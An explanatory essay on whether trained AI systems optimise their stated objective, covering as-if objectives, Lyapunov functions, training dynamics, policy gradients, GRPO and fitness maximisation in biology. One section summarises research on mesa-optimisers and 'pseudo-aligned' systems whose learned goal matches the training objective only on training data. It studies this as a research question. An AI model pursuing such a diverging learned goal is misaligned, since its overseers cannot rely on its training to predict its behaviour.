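# Do trained AI systems optimise the objective they were trained on? Maximands, Lyapunov functions and mesa-optimisation

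## What can it mean to say that a trained system optimises something?

In machine learning, engineers write down a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts the system until it does well by that measure, so they don't have to specify its behaviour rule by rule. Most of today's prominent AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, were built this way. People often say that the finished system "optimises" the measure, or even that it is trying to get a high score. Whether either description is true of a given system is an open research question. Evolutionary biologists have a similar, older dispute over whether natural selection maximises fitness, and some of the distinctions below come from them.

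"The system optimises X" can be a claim about the people who built the system, the process that trained it, the choices it makes, or the computation inside it. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and they require different evidence.

### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. It turns an input (an image, a sentence, the position of a robot) into an output by long chains of multiplication and addition, and a change in the weights changes the output. A loss is a number that measures how bad the outputs are. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks*, work with a common one, the squared loss. For m examples with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, and a network f with weights W, it is

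L(W) = (1/2m) · Σ ‖yᵢ − f(xᵢ; W)‖²

or, in words, half the average squared gap between the right answer and the network's answer.

Gradient descent is the usual way to lower a loss. The gradient ∇L(W) lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight rises. Each training step moves all the weights a little way against the slope:

W(k+1) = W(k) − η · ∇L(W(k))

where η is the step size. Computing the slope over all the data is slow, so engineers normally estimate it from a small random batch at each step, and the method then goes by the name of stochastic gradient descent. The estimates are right on average, though any single batch can push the weights the wrong way.

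Reinforcement learning is used for tasks that have no list of correct answers. An agent acts in an environment, and after each action the training code computes a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into an action, or into a probability for each available action. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the aim as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. When the policy is a neural network, training changes its weights to raise that sum. The policy does not need to receive the reward as an input, and nobody has to compute the reward after training.

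### Four claims about a corridor

In a simple example, an agent starts on the middle square of a corridor five squares long and takes two steps, each to the left or right. There is a green door at the right-hand end. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the door and 0 otherwise. The door stays in the same place throughout training.

One of the simplest policies that could learn this task has a single weight w, which sets the probability of stepping right to p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The agent must step right twice to reach the door, so the expected reward is p². The slope of p² with respect to w is 2p²(1 − p), which is positive for every w, so training always pushes w upward. If w starts at 0, the agent steps right half the time and its expected reward is 0.25. One step of size 1 along the exact slope raises w to 0.25 and the expected reward to about 0.32. Enough further steps bring the expected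 reward arbitrarily close to 1.

Someone who says that this policy optimises reaching the green door may only mean that its designers wrote down a reward for reaching the door. That is the stated objective, and anyone can check it by reading the training code. The claim would be true even if training had failed completely.

They may instead mean that training moved the weight in a way that made the agent reach the door more often. The slope calculation confirms this, but it also confirms some rival descriptions, because the same steps raised p, the tendency to go right, just as steadily.

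Another reading is about the finished policy's choices. Of the four possible sequences of two steps, only right-right ends at the door, and after long training the policy takes it almost every time. Its choices are then very nearly the best ones by the measure "reach green". This makes "reach green" an as-if objective of the policy, meaning a quantity for which its choices are optimal, whether or not anything inside the policy represents that quantity. Biologists make this type of claim when they say, as Grafen (2002) does in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, that natural selection leads organisms to act as if maximising their fitness.

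Or they may mean that the policy has an internal representation of green doors, looks through its options and selects the one that leads to a green door. This is plainly false of the one-weight policy, which consists of a single high number, has no input for colour and compares no options. A more elaborate policy could fit the description, for example by working out where each of the four sequences would end, scoring each end point and taking the sequence with the highest score. The criterion behind those scores would be what the literature calls a mesa-objective.

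### Quantities that rise and quantities that rank

Claims about training and claims about choices involve different mathematics, but they are easy to confuse because both seem to be about maximising something.

Behind a claim about choices stands an optimisation programme, which is a set of options together with a quantity that the chooser is to make as large as possible by choosing among them. The quantity is the programme's maximand. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, writes out a programme for an organism and its possible phenotypes (its traits of body and behaviour):

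max f(φ), with φ ∈ Φ

Here Φ is the set of options and f is the maximand. Grafen remarks that writing down the programme poses a problem without claiming that anything solves it. In the corridor, the options are the four sequences, and a maximand for "reach green" gives 1 to right-right and 0 to the others. Calling "reach green" a policy's as-if objective means saying that the policy solves this programme. The same programme applies to a policy that moves back and forth in the middle, but that policy doesn't solve it.

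A Lyapunov function comes from the theory of dynamical systems, the mathematics of things that change over time by a fixed rule. It is a function of a system's state that only ever moves one way as the system changes, and stands still only where the system is at rest. Gradient descent supplies a ready-made one, at least in an idealised form called gradient flow, in which the weights slide continuously downhill by the rule dW/dt = −∇L(W). The chain rule then gives

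dL/dt = ∇L · dW/dt = −‖∇L‖²

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient, so it keeps falling except where the gradient is zero, and there the weights stop moving. Rauch's lecture notes, *Gradient Systems*, compare such a path with that of a skier who follows the fall line at every point. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) states the same identity for the loss of a neural network. Some definitions of a Lyapunov function require more than this steady decrease. Rauch uses the term only when the resting point is a strict local minimum, lower than everything around it, and many networks have whole ranges of weight settings with equally low loss. This may be why *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) calls the loss a Lyapunov function only in a weaker, "positive semidefinite" sense.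 Actual training also takes finite steps based on noisy estimates of the gradient, and a single such step can raise the loss.

A Lyapunov function takes as its input the state of the whole system, which in training is the setting of the weights at a given moment, and it involves no options or chooser. A maximand takes an option as its input and ranks it against the other options open to the same chooser at the same time. Grafen makes this distinction for natural selection, where a population's average fitness is a function of its genetic state, not of what an individual animal could do.

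Having a Lyapunov function also doesn't guarantee that a system solves an optimisation programme, or vice versa. Rauch's notes describe a landscape with two bowls of unequal depth. A system that starts in the shallower bowl descends to that bowl's floor and stays there. Its height is a Lyapunov function in the looser sense, but the system never finds the lowest point, which is in the other bowl. Conversely, a program that lists the four corridor sequences and picks the best one solves its optimisation programme whether or not anything about it improves over time.

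The confusion is easy to make because one formula can play both roles. Expected reward rises during training when treated as a function of the weight w, and is highest for right-right when treated as a function of the steps taken. The rise describes the training process and does not show whether the policy ranks anything.

### Bottle caps, livers and mesa-optimisers

A system doesn't necessarily optimise a quantity just because the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, a 2018 blog post by Filan, gives the example of a lid on a bottle of water. Without the lid, the water would evaporate or spill. But the lid is only a rigid object, and its designer did the optimising by looking for a shape that would hold water. This comparison would be a convenient test for optimisation because it doesn't require looking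 inside the system, but it is not sufficient.

Requiring that an optimiser be simpler to describe by its goal than by its mechanism would rule out the lid, but not Filan's second example, his own liver. The liver is a complicated organ, he would be dead and earning nothing without it, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything it could do that would leave him much richer. Even with the added requirement, the test implies that his liver optimises his bank balance. The test also excludes some real optimisers, as Filan later noted in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. For example, a conveyor belt in the corridor might be set up to carry the agent to the door whenever the agent did not walk there. A planner that searches for the route would still be optimising, although the reward would be no lower without the planner.

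Filan concluded that a definition should refer to the algorithm that the system runs. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) adopted this idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and reused his bottle cap example. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar options for ones that score high on an objective function that the system itself explicitly represents. Gradient descent, which searches through settings of the weights, is an optimiser under this definition, and so is a planning program. A bottle cap is not, and in general neither is a network that classifies images, although both are products of optimisation.

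Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser and the stated objective the base objective. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call the network a mesa-optimiser and the criterion by which it selects among its options its mesa-objective. ("Mesa" serves as the opposite of "meta".) The mesa-optimiser is the network itself, running a certain kind of algorithm, not a small agent inside it. No programmer specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion training arrived at that performed well in training. A network need not search at all, so it may have no mesa-objective. Whether trained networks do search has to be determined by experiment.

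The same paper distinguishes the mesa-objective from the "behavioural objective", which is roughly its term for an as-if objective, and shows that every object has a behavioural objective. Any object, even a bottle cap, perfectly maximises a quantity that equals 1 if the object behaves as it actually does and 0 otherwise. An as-if objective is informative only when it is simple enough to predict something that nobody has yet observed.

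The definition of a mesa-optimiser depends on "search" and "explicitly represents", and there is no agreed test for either. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the field has no formal specification of optimisation, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for pursuing a coherent goal. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found the definition he was asking for. There may be no sharp boundary anyway. The forum post *Optimisation* distinguishes behaviour that some process selected for its results from behaviour that follows predictions of how to get those results, and finds that many systems mix the two. A reader of Filan's post suggested judging by robustness. An ordinary cap keeps the bottle shut in a narrow range of circumstances, while a true optimiser would keep it shut in a far wider range, including when people try to get it off.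 This test doesn't examine the mechanism, but it does address what matters in practice, which is how the system behaves in unfamiliar conditions.

### What the answer predicts

Inside the training corridor, "reach green", "go right" and "get reward" are indistinguishable. The sequence right-right ends on the green door, ends as far right as possible and earns the reward, and every other sequence does worse on all three counts. More training of the same kind would not help distinguish them, because a policy that heads for green and one that heads right earn the same reward in every episode.

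Changes to the corridor do separate them. The table gives the best two steps by each measure, assuming that reaching the door still earns the reward.

| Candidate objective | Training: green door at right | Green door at left | Blue door at right, green poster at left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach green | right, right | left, left | left, left |
| Go right | right, right | right, right | right, right |
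| Get reward | right, right | left, left | right, right |

Even these two changes leave "reach a door" tied with "get reward", and it would take a further one to split them.

An observer can't tell from the stated objective which row to expect. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, after training the policy's output depends on its weights and no longer on the base objective. Because training raised the reward, there is good reason to expect high reward in corridors like the old one, but much weaker reason to expect it elsewhere. The corridor is a variation on their example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which all the doors happen to be red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go reliably to the doors or just as reliably to the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, they call it pseudo-aligned, because its mesa-objective agreed with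 the base objective on the training data but was not guaranteed to agree beyond it.

An as-if objective can also fall short if the evidence for it comes from too few situations. The one-weight policy and a planner that scores each sequence by how far right it ends would both match the "go right" row in every column. They would behave differently in a longer corridor where a crate blocks the way and the entrance to a side passage around it lies a few squares back to the left. The one-weight policy would keep walking into the crate. The planner, if it can predict where the passage leads, would turn left, go round the crate and continue to the right-hand end. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about systems like the planner, because their competence can carry over to a new situation when the objective does not. They also describe their work as speculative and say that the conditions under which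 training produces such systems are very poorly understood.

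## Does training steadily improve a fixed quantity?

A Lyapunov function for training would be a quantity, computed from the network's weights, that every training step moves in the same direction. The loss is the obvious candidate. If it qualifies, training optimises the stated objective in one strict sense, whatever the finished network goes on to do. If only some other quantity qualifies, or none does, the stated objective is an imperfect guide even to the training process. Biologists similarly ask whether natural selection always increases a population's mean fitness.

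### Step size and curvature

The loss does qualify under gradient flow, where it falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient. Real training moves in steps, and a step can overshoot. Take a single weight w with the loss L(w) = ½λw², where the curvature λ measures how fast the slope changes as w moves. The slope is λw, so one step of gradient descent gives

w_new = (1 − ηλ) · w

and multiplies the loss by (1 − ηλ)². The loss falls only if the step size η is below 2/λ. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a loss that has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. The limit for the steep direction is 2/20 = 0.1. A step size of 0.09 multiplies that direction's share of the loss by 0.64 each time, while a step size of 0.11 multiplies it by 1.44, so that it grows without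 bound.

A similar guarantee holds for any smooth loss. If the curvature nowhere exceeds λ along the step, then

L(W_new) ≤ L(W) − η(1 − ηλ/2) · ‖∇L(W)‖²

and the loss falls at every step with η below 2/λ, except where the gradient is zero. Full-batch gradient descent, which computes the slope over all the data, therefore has the loss as a Lyapunov function whenever its steps are small enough for the terrain.

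### Finite steps follow a slightly different loss

Steps that are small enough to lower the loss still don't follow the path of gradient flow. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked out where they go instead. Write f for the direction of movement, which is −∇L, and f′ for its matrix of derivatives. In time η, the flow reaches W + ηf + ½η²f′f, plus smaller terms, because the slope changes along the way. A gradient step reaches only W + ηf. To make a flow land where the step lands, one has to add a correction of −½ηf′f to its direction, and this correction happens to be the downhill direction of another function, (η/4)‖∇L‖². Gradient descent therefore stays closer to gradient flow on a modified loss:

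L̃(W) = L(W) + (η/4) · ‖∇L(W)‖²

One step of gradient descent differs from gradient flow on the modified loss by an error of order η³, compared with η² for flow on the original loss. On the one-weight quadratic with λ = 1, η = 0.1 and w = 1, a step takes the weight to 0.9. In the same time, flow on the original loss would take it to 0.9048, and flow on the modified loss would take it to 0.9003.

The extra term favours routes with gentle slopes. It vanishes wherever the gradient is zero, so the two losses have the same global minima, and Barrett and Dherin note that it doesn't help training escape from poor local minima. But when there are many minima, it affects which one training reaches. They fitted the model y = abx, with weights a and b, to a single data point. Every pair with ab = y/x fits perfectly. Training with larger steps ended at pairs with smaller a² + b², although the stated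 objective has the same value for every perfect fit.

The modified loss is nearly as good a candidate as the one it replaces, but it is less fixed because it contains the step size, which engineers commonly change during training. When training uses random batches, the correction for each step also depends on the batch, as *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) explains. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the analysis to random batches, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends it to Adam and RMSProp, two widely used methods that adapt the step size for each weight. All these results are approximations for small steps. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) restates the original result, again requiring a sufficiently smooth loss and a sufficiently small step.

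### The edge of stability

In full-batch training, practical step sizes mostly don't meet the 2/λ condition. Cohen and colleagues tracked the sharpness of the loss during training, meaning its curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The sharpness tended to keep rising as long as it was below 2/η, where η is the step size. In one image classifier they trained by gradient flow, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

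They then trained a small network with a step size of 0.01, for which the limit is 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights started to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. The swings grew, as they would on a quadratic, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. The loss then came back down, whereas on a quadratic it would have kept growing. From then on it fluctuated over short stretches but fell over long ones, while the sharpness hovered at or just above the limit. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. Smaller steps avoid it but slow training down. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps with a step size small enough to stay stable and 1,000 with a larger one. For standard networks trained on a common set of small photographs, they describe the stable step sizes as "completely unreasonable".

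So the loss is not a Lyapunov function of ordinary full-batch gradient descent on neural networks, at least from one step to the next, though it may be close to one. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) studies the path that remains after averaging out the swings. When the weights are displaced by x along the sharpest direction, the gradient contains the slope at the centre of the swing, a term that drives the swing, and a term ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness. Over a full swing, the driving term cancels because x is positive half the time and negative the other half, but the last term remains because x² is never negative. Swinging therefore pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, which makes the swings smaller.

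Cohen and colleagues call the averaged path the central flow. It moves downhill on the loss, but leaves out any movement that would raise the sharpness above 2/η. They prove that the loss never rises along this path, and that it falls no faster than the rate for ordinary gradient flow, which is the squared size of the gradient. The loss at the actual weights is higher because they are on the walls of a valley, while their average is near its floor.

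The central flow supports much of the ordinary claim that training lowers the loss, but the loss that falls steadily is the loss along a smoothed path. Nobody can work out that path from the weights at one moment, and the step size limits where it can go. The derivation of the central flow is also informal, though the flow accurately predicted the long-run course of training on a range of networks. It was less accurate at large step sizes and after large spikes in the loss. In these tests, Barrett and Dherin's modified loss was only slightly better than plain gradient flow in the stable regime, and it failed at the edge of stability. It also fails on the quadratic, where flow on the modified loss shrinks the weight smoothly at any step size, while the real steps diverge if the step size is too large.

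### Noise from random batches

When the gradient comes from a random batch, the loss can rise even if the step size is tiny. Suppose a dataset has two examples with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². The average loss is ½(w² + 1), which is lowest at w = 0. From there, a step of size 0.1 using either example alone moves w to 0.1 or −0.1 and raises the average loss from 0.5 to 0.505. Since both possible batches raise the loss, the expected loss rises too. The expected loss falls at each step when w is far from zero, but near zero the sampling noise outweighs this decrease, so w keeps fluctuating around zero.

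One way to recover a steadily falling quantity is to follow the probability distribution of the weights over many imagined runs. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, do this for a continuous-time model of training in which random batches act like random kicks. They assume that the distribution settles into a unique steady state, ρ*, and define a potential Φ that is low where ρ* is high. They then show that this quantity falls steadily:

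F(ρ) = E[Φ(W)] − (η/2b) · H(ρ) + constant

where ρ is the current distribution, b is the batch size and H(ρ) is the entropy of the distribution, which measures how spread out it is.

The existence of F is not very surprising, since a distance of this kind from the steady state never rises in any memoryless random process that has one. The result about Φ is more interesting. Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction, and in the networks that Chaudhari and Soatto measured, the noise was confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the available directions. So in their model, stochastic gradient descent settles where Φ is low, which need not be where the loss is low. They also conclude that the most likely paths are closed loops in the space of weights, but this requires a further assumption, borrowed from thermodynamics, about the part of the motion that does not come from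 Φ.

Chaudhari and Soatto's evidence for loops comes from a small network trained on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 passes through the data. The path of the weights contained slow periodic components that purely random jitter would not produce. This supports the claim that the noise has structure, but it is weak evidence about large models. They point out that practical training lasts only a few passes and moves in discrete steps, whereas their theory describes a continuous process that has reached its steady state.

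### Updates that are not the slope of any function

Everything so far started from the gradient of a loss. Some learning rules move the weights in a direction that is not the gradient of any function at all, and there is a simple test for this. Let F(θ) be the direction in which the rule moves the parameters θ. If F is the gradient of a function J with continuous second derivatives, then differentiating J in either order gives the same result, so for every pair of parameters i and j

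∂Fᵢ/∂θⱼ = ∂Fⱼ/∂θᵢ

F can be the gradient of a function only if its matrix of derivatives is symmetric. Intuitively, a walker who goes round a closed loop on a hillside returns to the starting height, so a field that pushes the walker forward all the way round cannot be the slope of a hill.

Temporal-difference learning fails the test. Reinforcement learning often uses this method to estimate the value of a state, meaning the total reward that an agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The estimate is a weighted sum of features, V(s) = θ·φ(s). After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, the method computes the error

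δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and moves θ in the direction δφ(s), which brings the estimate for s closer to the reward plus the discounted estimate for s′. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) gives the argument against an objective. If δφ(s) were a gradient, its cross-derivatives would match, but they differ by γ(φᵢ(s′)φⱼ(s) − φⱼ(s′)φᵢ(s)), which is generally not zero. The cause is that the rule treats the estimate for s′ as a fixed target even though it depends on the same parameters.

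Long-run behaviour depends on the average over all transitions. *Representations for Stable Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits a 1993 paper by Barnard with finding that, except in special circumstances, the method's updates are not the gradient of any well-defined objective. One exception is a reversible policy, under which the agent goes from s to s′ as often as from s′ to s in the long run. The mismatches then cancel in pairs, and *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* (2018) shows that the average step is a true gradient.

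A rule that follows no gradient can still have a Lyapunov function. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) explains that, for temporal-difference learning with a weighted sum of features, the matrix that governs the average update is negative definite, though not symmetric. The average update therefore always has a component pointing towards the resting point θ*, so the squared distance ‖θ − θ*‖² falls steadily in the continuous version. In *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, Liu and Olshevsky (2020) construct a function that combines the error in the value estimates, relative to those at θ*, with the error in how the estimates change from one state to the next. The average update makes the same progress towards θ*, up to a constant factor, as a gradient descent step on this function, although it also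 moves sideways.

These guarantees assume that the policy is fixed and keeps visiting every state, that the data comes from following that policy, and that no feature is a linear combination of the others. The method can diverge if a neural network replaces the weighted sum.

### Is the policy gradient a gradient?

Policy gradient methods train the policy itself. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) showed that a common version need not have an objective, despite the name. The usual objective is the discounted return, in which a reward that arrives t steps into the episode is multiplied by γᵗ. The exact gradient of this objective applies the discount twice. It discounts each reward by how long after an action it arrives, and it also multiplies the whole contribution of an action taken at step t by γᵗ. Most implementations leave out the second factor.

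The corridor from the previous section can serve as their counterexample if the agent has a separate weight for each square. Let p₁ be the probability of going right from the middle square and p₂ the probability of going right from the next one, each with its own weight. The reward arrives only if the agent goes right twice, which has probability p₁p₂. Without the outer discount, the expected update is

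F₁ = γ · p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂

F₂ = p₁ · p₂(1 − p₂)

The derivative of F₁ with respect to the second weight is γp₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂). The derivative of F₂ with respect to the first weight is the same expression without γ. When γ is below 1, these derivatives differ at every setting of the weights, so no function has this update as its gradient, even in a small region. When γ = 1, there is no discount to leave out, and the update is the gradient of p₁p₂.

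In this example, both components of the update are positive whenever γ is above 0, so training raises p₁ and p₂, which raises the expected reward. The expected reward is therefore a Lyapunov function here, even though the update is not its gradient.

Training does worse in another example from Nota and Thomas. The agent chooses between actions A and B, and its probability p of choosing A must be the same in every state. In the first state, A earns 1 and B earns −1. In the next, A earns 4 less than B immediately, but leads to a reward of 100, whereas B leads to −100. With γ = 0, the update counts only immediate rewards. The first state contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update of the weight that sets p, and the next contributes −4p(1 − p), so the total is always negative. Training therefore drives the agent towards always choosing B, which gives the lowest possible return with or without discounting.

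In this case the update has an objective, as any smooth update with a single weight does. The update is the exact gradient of −2p, while the discounted return is 2p − 1. Training therefore steadily improves a fixed quantity, which is the stated objective with its sign reversed, up to a constant. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and say that similar examples exist for long tasks with γ at 0.99 or higher.

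They also reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight leave out the outer discount, and only one of the accompanying papers points this out. Their theorem covers updates summed over episodes, with data from the current policy and exact action values. It doesn't cover methods that reuse old data or rescale the gradient, so it does not settle what those algorithms do as a whole. It also doesn't explain why methods without the outer discount work well in practice, which they call an open question. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the same update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return, which is often what engineers care about.

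### Two learners with opposed objectives

A fixed objective is also hard to find when two systems train against each other. Suppose one player controls x and wants the product xy to be small, while the other controls y and wants it to be large. If both follow their own gradients continuously, then

dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x

The squared distance from the origin, x² + y², changes at a rate of −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the players circle the origin for ever, and xy rises and falls as they go. No quantity that depends only on their position can fall all the way round, because after one lap it would have to be lower than it was at the same point.

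If both players take steps of size 0.1 simultaneously, the new values are x − 0.1y and y + 0.1x. Their squares add up to 1.01(x² + y²), so the squared distance from the origin grows by 1% a step and doubles in about 70 steps. Barrett and Dherin's method of correction explains why. For a single loss, the correction −½ηf′f penalises steep slopes. For this game, the same formula gives a push of (η/2) times the current position, directly away from the origin. If the players instead take turns, each responding to the other's latest move, x² + y² − 0.1xy stays constant and they remain on an ellipse.

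Any learning rule's matrix of derivatives splits into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, whose entries change sign when rows and columns are swapped. If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the rule follows the gradient of some function. In the xy game the symmetric part is zero and the motion is pure rotation. Most games have both parts, so whether they settle down depends on the balance between them. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces fake data and another learns to detect it. Barrett and Dherin mention that several groups have stabilised these networks by penalising large gradients. The xy game suggests how this can work. The squared length of its update is x² + y², and if both players also descend that function, their circular path becomes an inward spiral.

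Self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself, can cycle in the same way. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always learns to beat its previous version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before it but is no better than the version three rounds earlier. A win rate against the current opponent is therefore poor evidence of steady improvement in any fixed quantity.

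### Why bare existence says little

A theorem by the mathematician Charles Conley seems to contradict all this. He proved that every continuous flow on a compact space, roughly one that is bounded and includes its edges, has a generalised Lyapunov function. This function falls along every path except among recurring points, which are points the system could return to if it received arbitrarily small nudges on the way. On each connected set of recurring points, the function is constant.

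For the xy game on a disc around the origin, every point recurs. Small nudges can move the players from one circle to the next, so the whole disc forms one connected set. The function that Conley's theorem guarantees is therefore constant on the disc and gives no information about the game. In other systems, the function may fall until the system enters a cycle and then stay constant.

The theorem also doesn't determine what the function measures. In the xy game with simultaneous steps, minus the squared distance from the origin falls at every step, so it is a Lyapunov function away from the origin, but its fall shows only that the players are getting further from the solution. A claim that training optimises something is informative when it names the quantity and that quantity can be compared with the stated objective.

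### Reinforcement learning of language models

For language models, the stated objective of reinforcement learning is usually the expected reward of the model's answers to a set of prompts. A common algorithm is GRPO, which *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes. For each prompt, the training code samples a group of answers, scores them, subtracts the group's average score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. The update makes answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. Clipping restrains each update by limiting how much a change in probability can raise the objective, and a penalty discourages the model from moving too far from a fixed reference model. Basic GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score, so the missing discount that Nota and Thomas found is not a problem here.

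*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) notes that, without the division by the standard deviation, the basic update is proportional to an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward. Clipping introduces a bias once the training code makes several updates from the same batch of answers.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, the model gets a given prompt right with probability p, and the group is large. The standard deviation is then √(p(1 − p)), and the update is the gradient of p divided by that number. This is the exact gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), summed over prompts. Apart from clipping and noise, training still improves a fixed quantity, but that quantity weights prompts differently from the expected reward. For example, a change that takes one prompt from 98% to 99% correct and another from 50% to 48% lowers the average success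 rate but raises this quantity.

*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) analyses how step size affects convergence when the rewards come from automatic checks of correctness. But even when expected reward rises at every step, the probability of the best answer can collapse, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. Suppose a model gives an answer worth 1 with probability 0.1, an answer worth 0.9 with probability 0.7 and a worthless one with probability 0.2. One exact gradient step of size 1 on the three answers' scores (the numbers that the model turns into probabilities) raises the expected reward from 0.73 to 0.76 but lowers the probability of the best answer from 10% to 9.7%, because the second-best answer is more common and its score rises faster.

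In the case that Huang and colleagues construct, the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best answer. During training, this number becomes exponentially large as the required accuracy increases, and so does the number of steps needed to reach that accuracy. Their proof uses exact gradients and a separate score for every answer, so the increase isn't caused by noise or a limited network, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't prevent it. This is a worst case for a constructed problem and doesn't show how often the same thing happens in practice. It does show that a rising reward curve can be misleading, because expected reward is a valid Lyapunov function throughout training even though the policy moves away from the answers that maximise it for a very long stretch.

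Huang and colleagues analyse the remedy of replacing the reference model at intervals with the latest policy. Each replacement changes the penalised objective, but the expected reward can still rise from one round to the next. If each round finds the policy that maximises expected reward minus the penalty, the new policy's expected reward must be at least as high as the old one's, because the old policy is now the reference and incurs no penalty.

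No such argument applies when engineers also update the reward model, the network that supplies the scores when there is no automatic check. Each round may improve the policy by the current scores, but those scores differ from the ones used in the previous round. If the updates bring the reward model steadily closer to some fixed standard, training may eventually improve the policy by that standard. The updates could also make the policy and the reward model cycle. Suppose a policy learns to write longer answers while the reward model gives them higher scores, and each update of the reward model lowers the score for whatever has become too common. Let x be the reward model's bonus for length and y the policy's tendency to write at length, both measured from a balanced point. In the simplest version, y rises at rate x and x falls at rate y, which are the equations of the xy game. The policy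 would improve by the current scores whenever it moved, but its answers would alternately grow longer and shorter without end.

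## Does natural selection maximise fitness?

Biologists who study animal behaviour usually assume that natural selection maximises fitness, roughly the number of offspring an organism leaves. Most population geneticists, who study how the frequencies of gene variants change over generations, doubt that this assumption can be justified in general. Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* distinguishes four versions of the claim, two about a population's mean fitness and two about individual organisms.

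| | At equilibrium | During change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: away from equilibrium, selection reliably pushes a population towards higher mean fitness |
| Individual fitness | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the feasible trait that gives it the highest fitness | MAX-D: away from equilibrium, selection reliably pushes a population towards that state |

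If MAX-B is true, mean fitness is a Lyapunov function for a population on which only selection acts. MAX-C is the claim that organisms at equilibrium solve an optimisation programme whose maximand is their own fitness.

Both claims about mean fitness come from the geneticist Sewall Wright's 1932 metaphor of populations climbing an "adaptive landscape" towards peaks of mean fitness. Either claim could be true without the other. A population might climb reliably but stop halfway up a slope, or selection might fail to bring it to a peak where it would have stayed.

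### Where mean fitness does rise

Mean fitness does rise in the simplest model of a sexual population. The model has one locus, which is a place in the genome where a gene sits, and two alleles, or versions of that gene, A and a. Each organism carries two copies. If A has frequency p and a has frequency q = 1 − p, random mating produces the genotypes AA, Aa and aa in proportions p², 2pq and q², so mean fitness is

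w̄ = p²·w(AA) + 2pq·w(Aa) + q²·w(aa)

Alleles whose carriers survive more often become more common. Working out the change in p over one generation gives

Δp = (pq / 2w̄) · dw̄/dp

Δp has the same sign as the slope, so the frequency of A always moves in the direction that raises mean fitness. Suppose 90% of AA, 60% of Aa and 30% of aa survive to breed, and the two alleles start equally common. The mean survival rate is 60%. In the next generation, the frequency of A rises from 50% to 62.5%, and mean survival rises to 67.5%.

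The formula alone doesn't rule out a step so large that the population overshoots a peak. Proofs from 1959, which Birch cites, show that mean fitness reliably increases and is at a maximum at each stable equilibrium. MAX-A and MAX-B are therefore true of this model, but the claims about individuals can still fail. If Aa is the fittest genotype, as with the sickle-cell gene in places with malaria, both alleles persist and mating keeps producing the less fit AA and aa.

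The proofs assume random mating, genotypes that differ only in survival, and survival rates that don't depend on how common each genotype is. According to Birch, the result no longer holds if any of these assumptions is relaxed or a second locus affects fitness.

### Two genes and recombination

In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran studied the standard two-locus model. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) lists three negative results that Moran proved: mean fitness is not a function of the allele frequencies alone, the population's resting states do not generally coincide with the flat points of mean fitness, and mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

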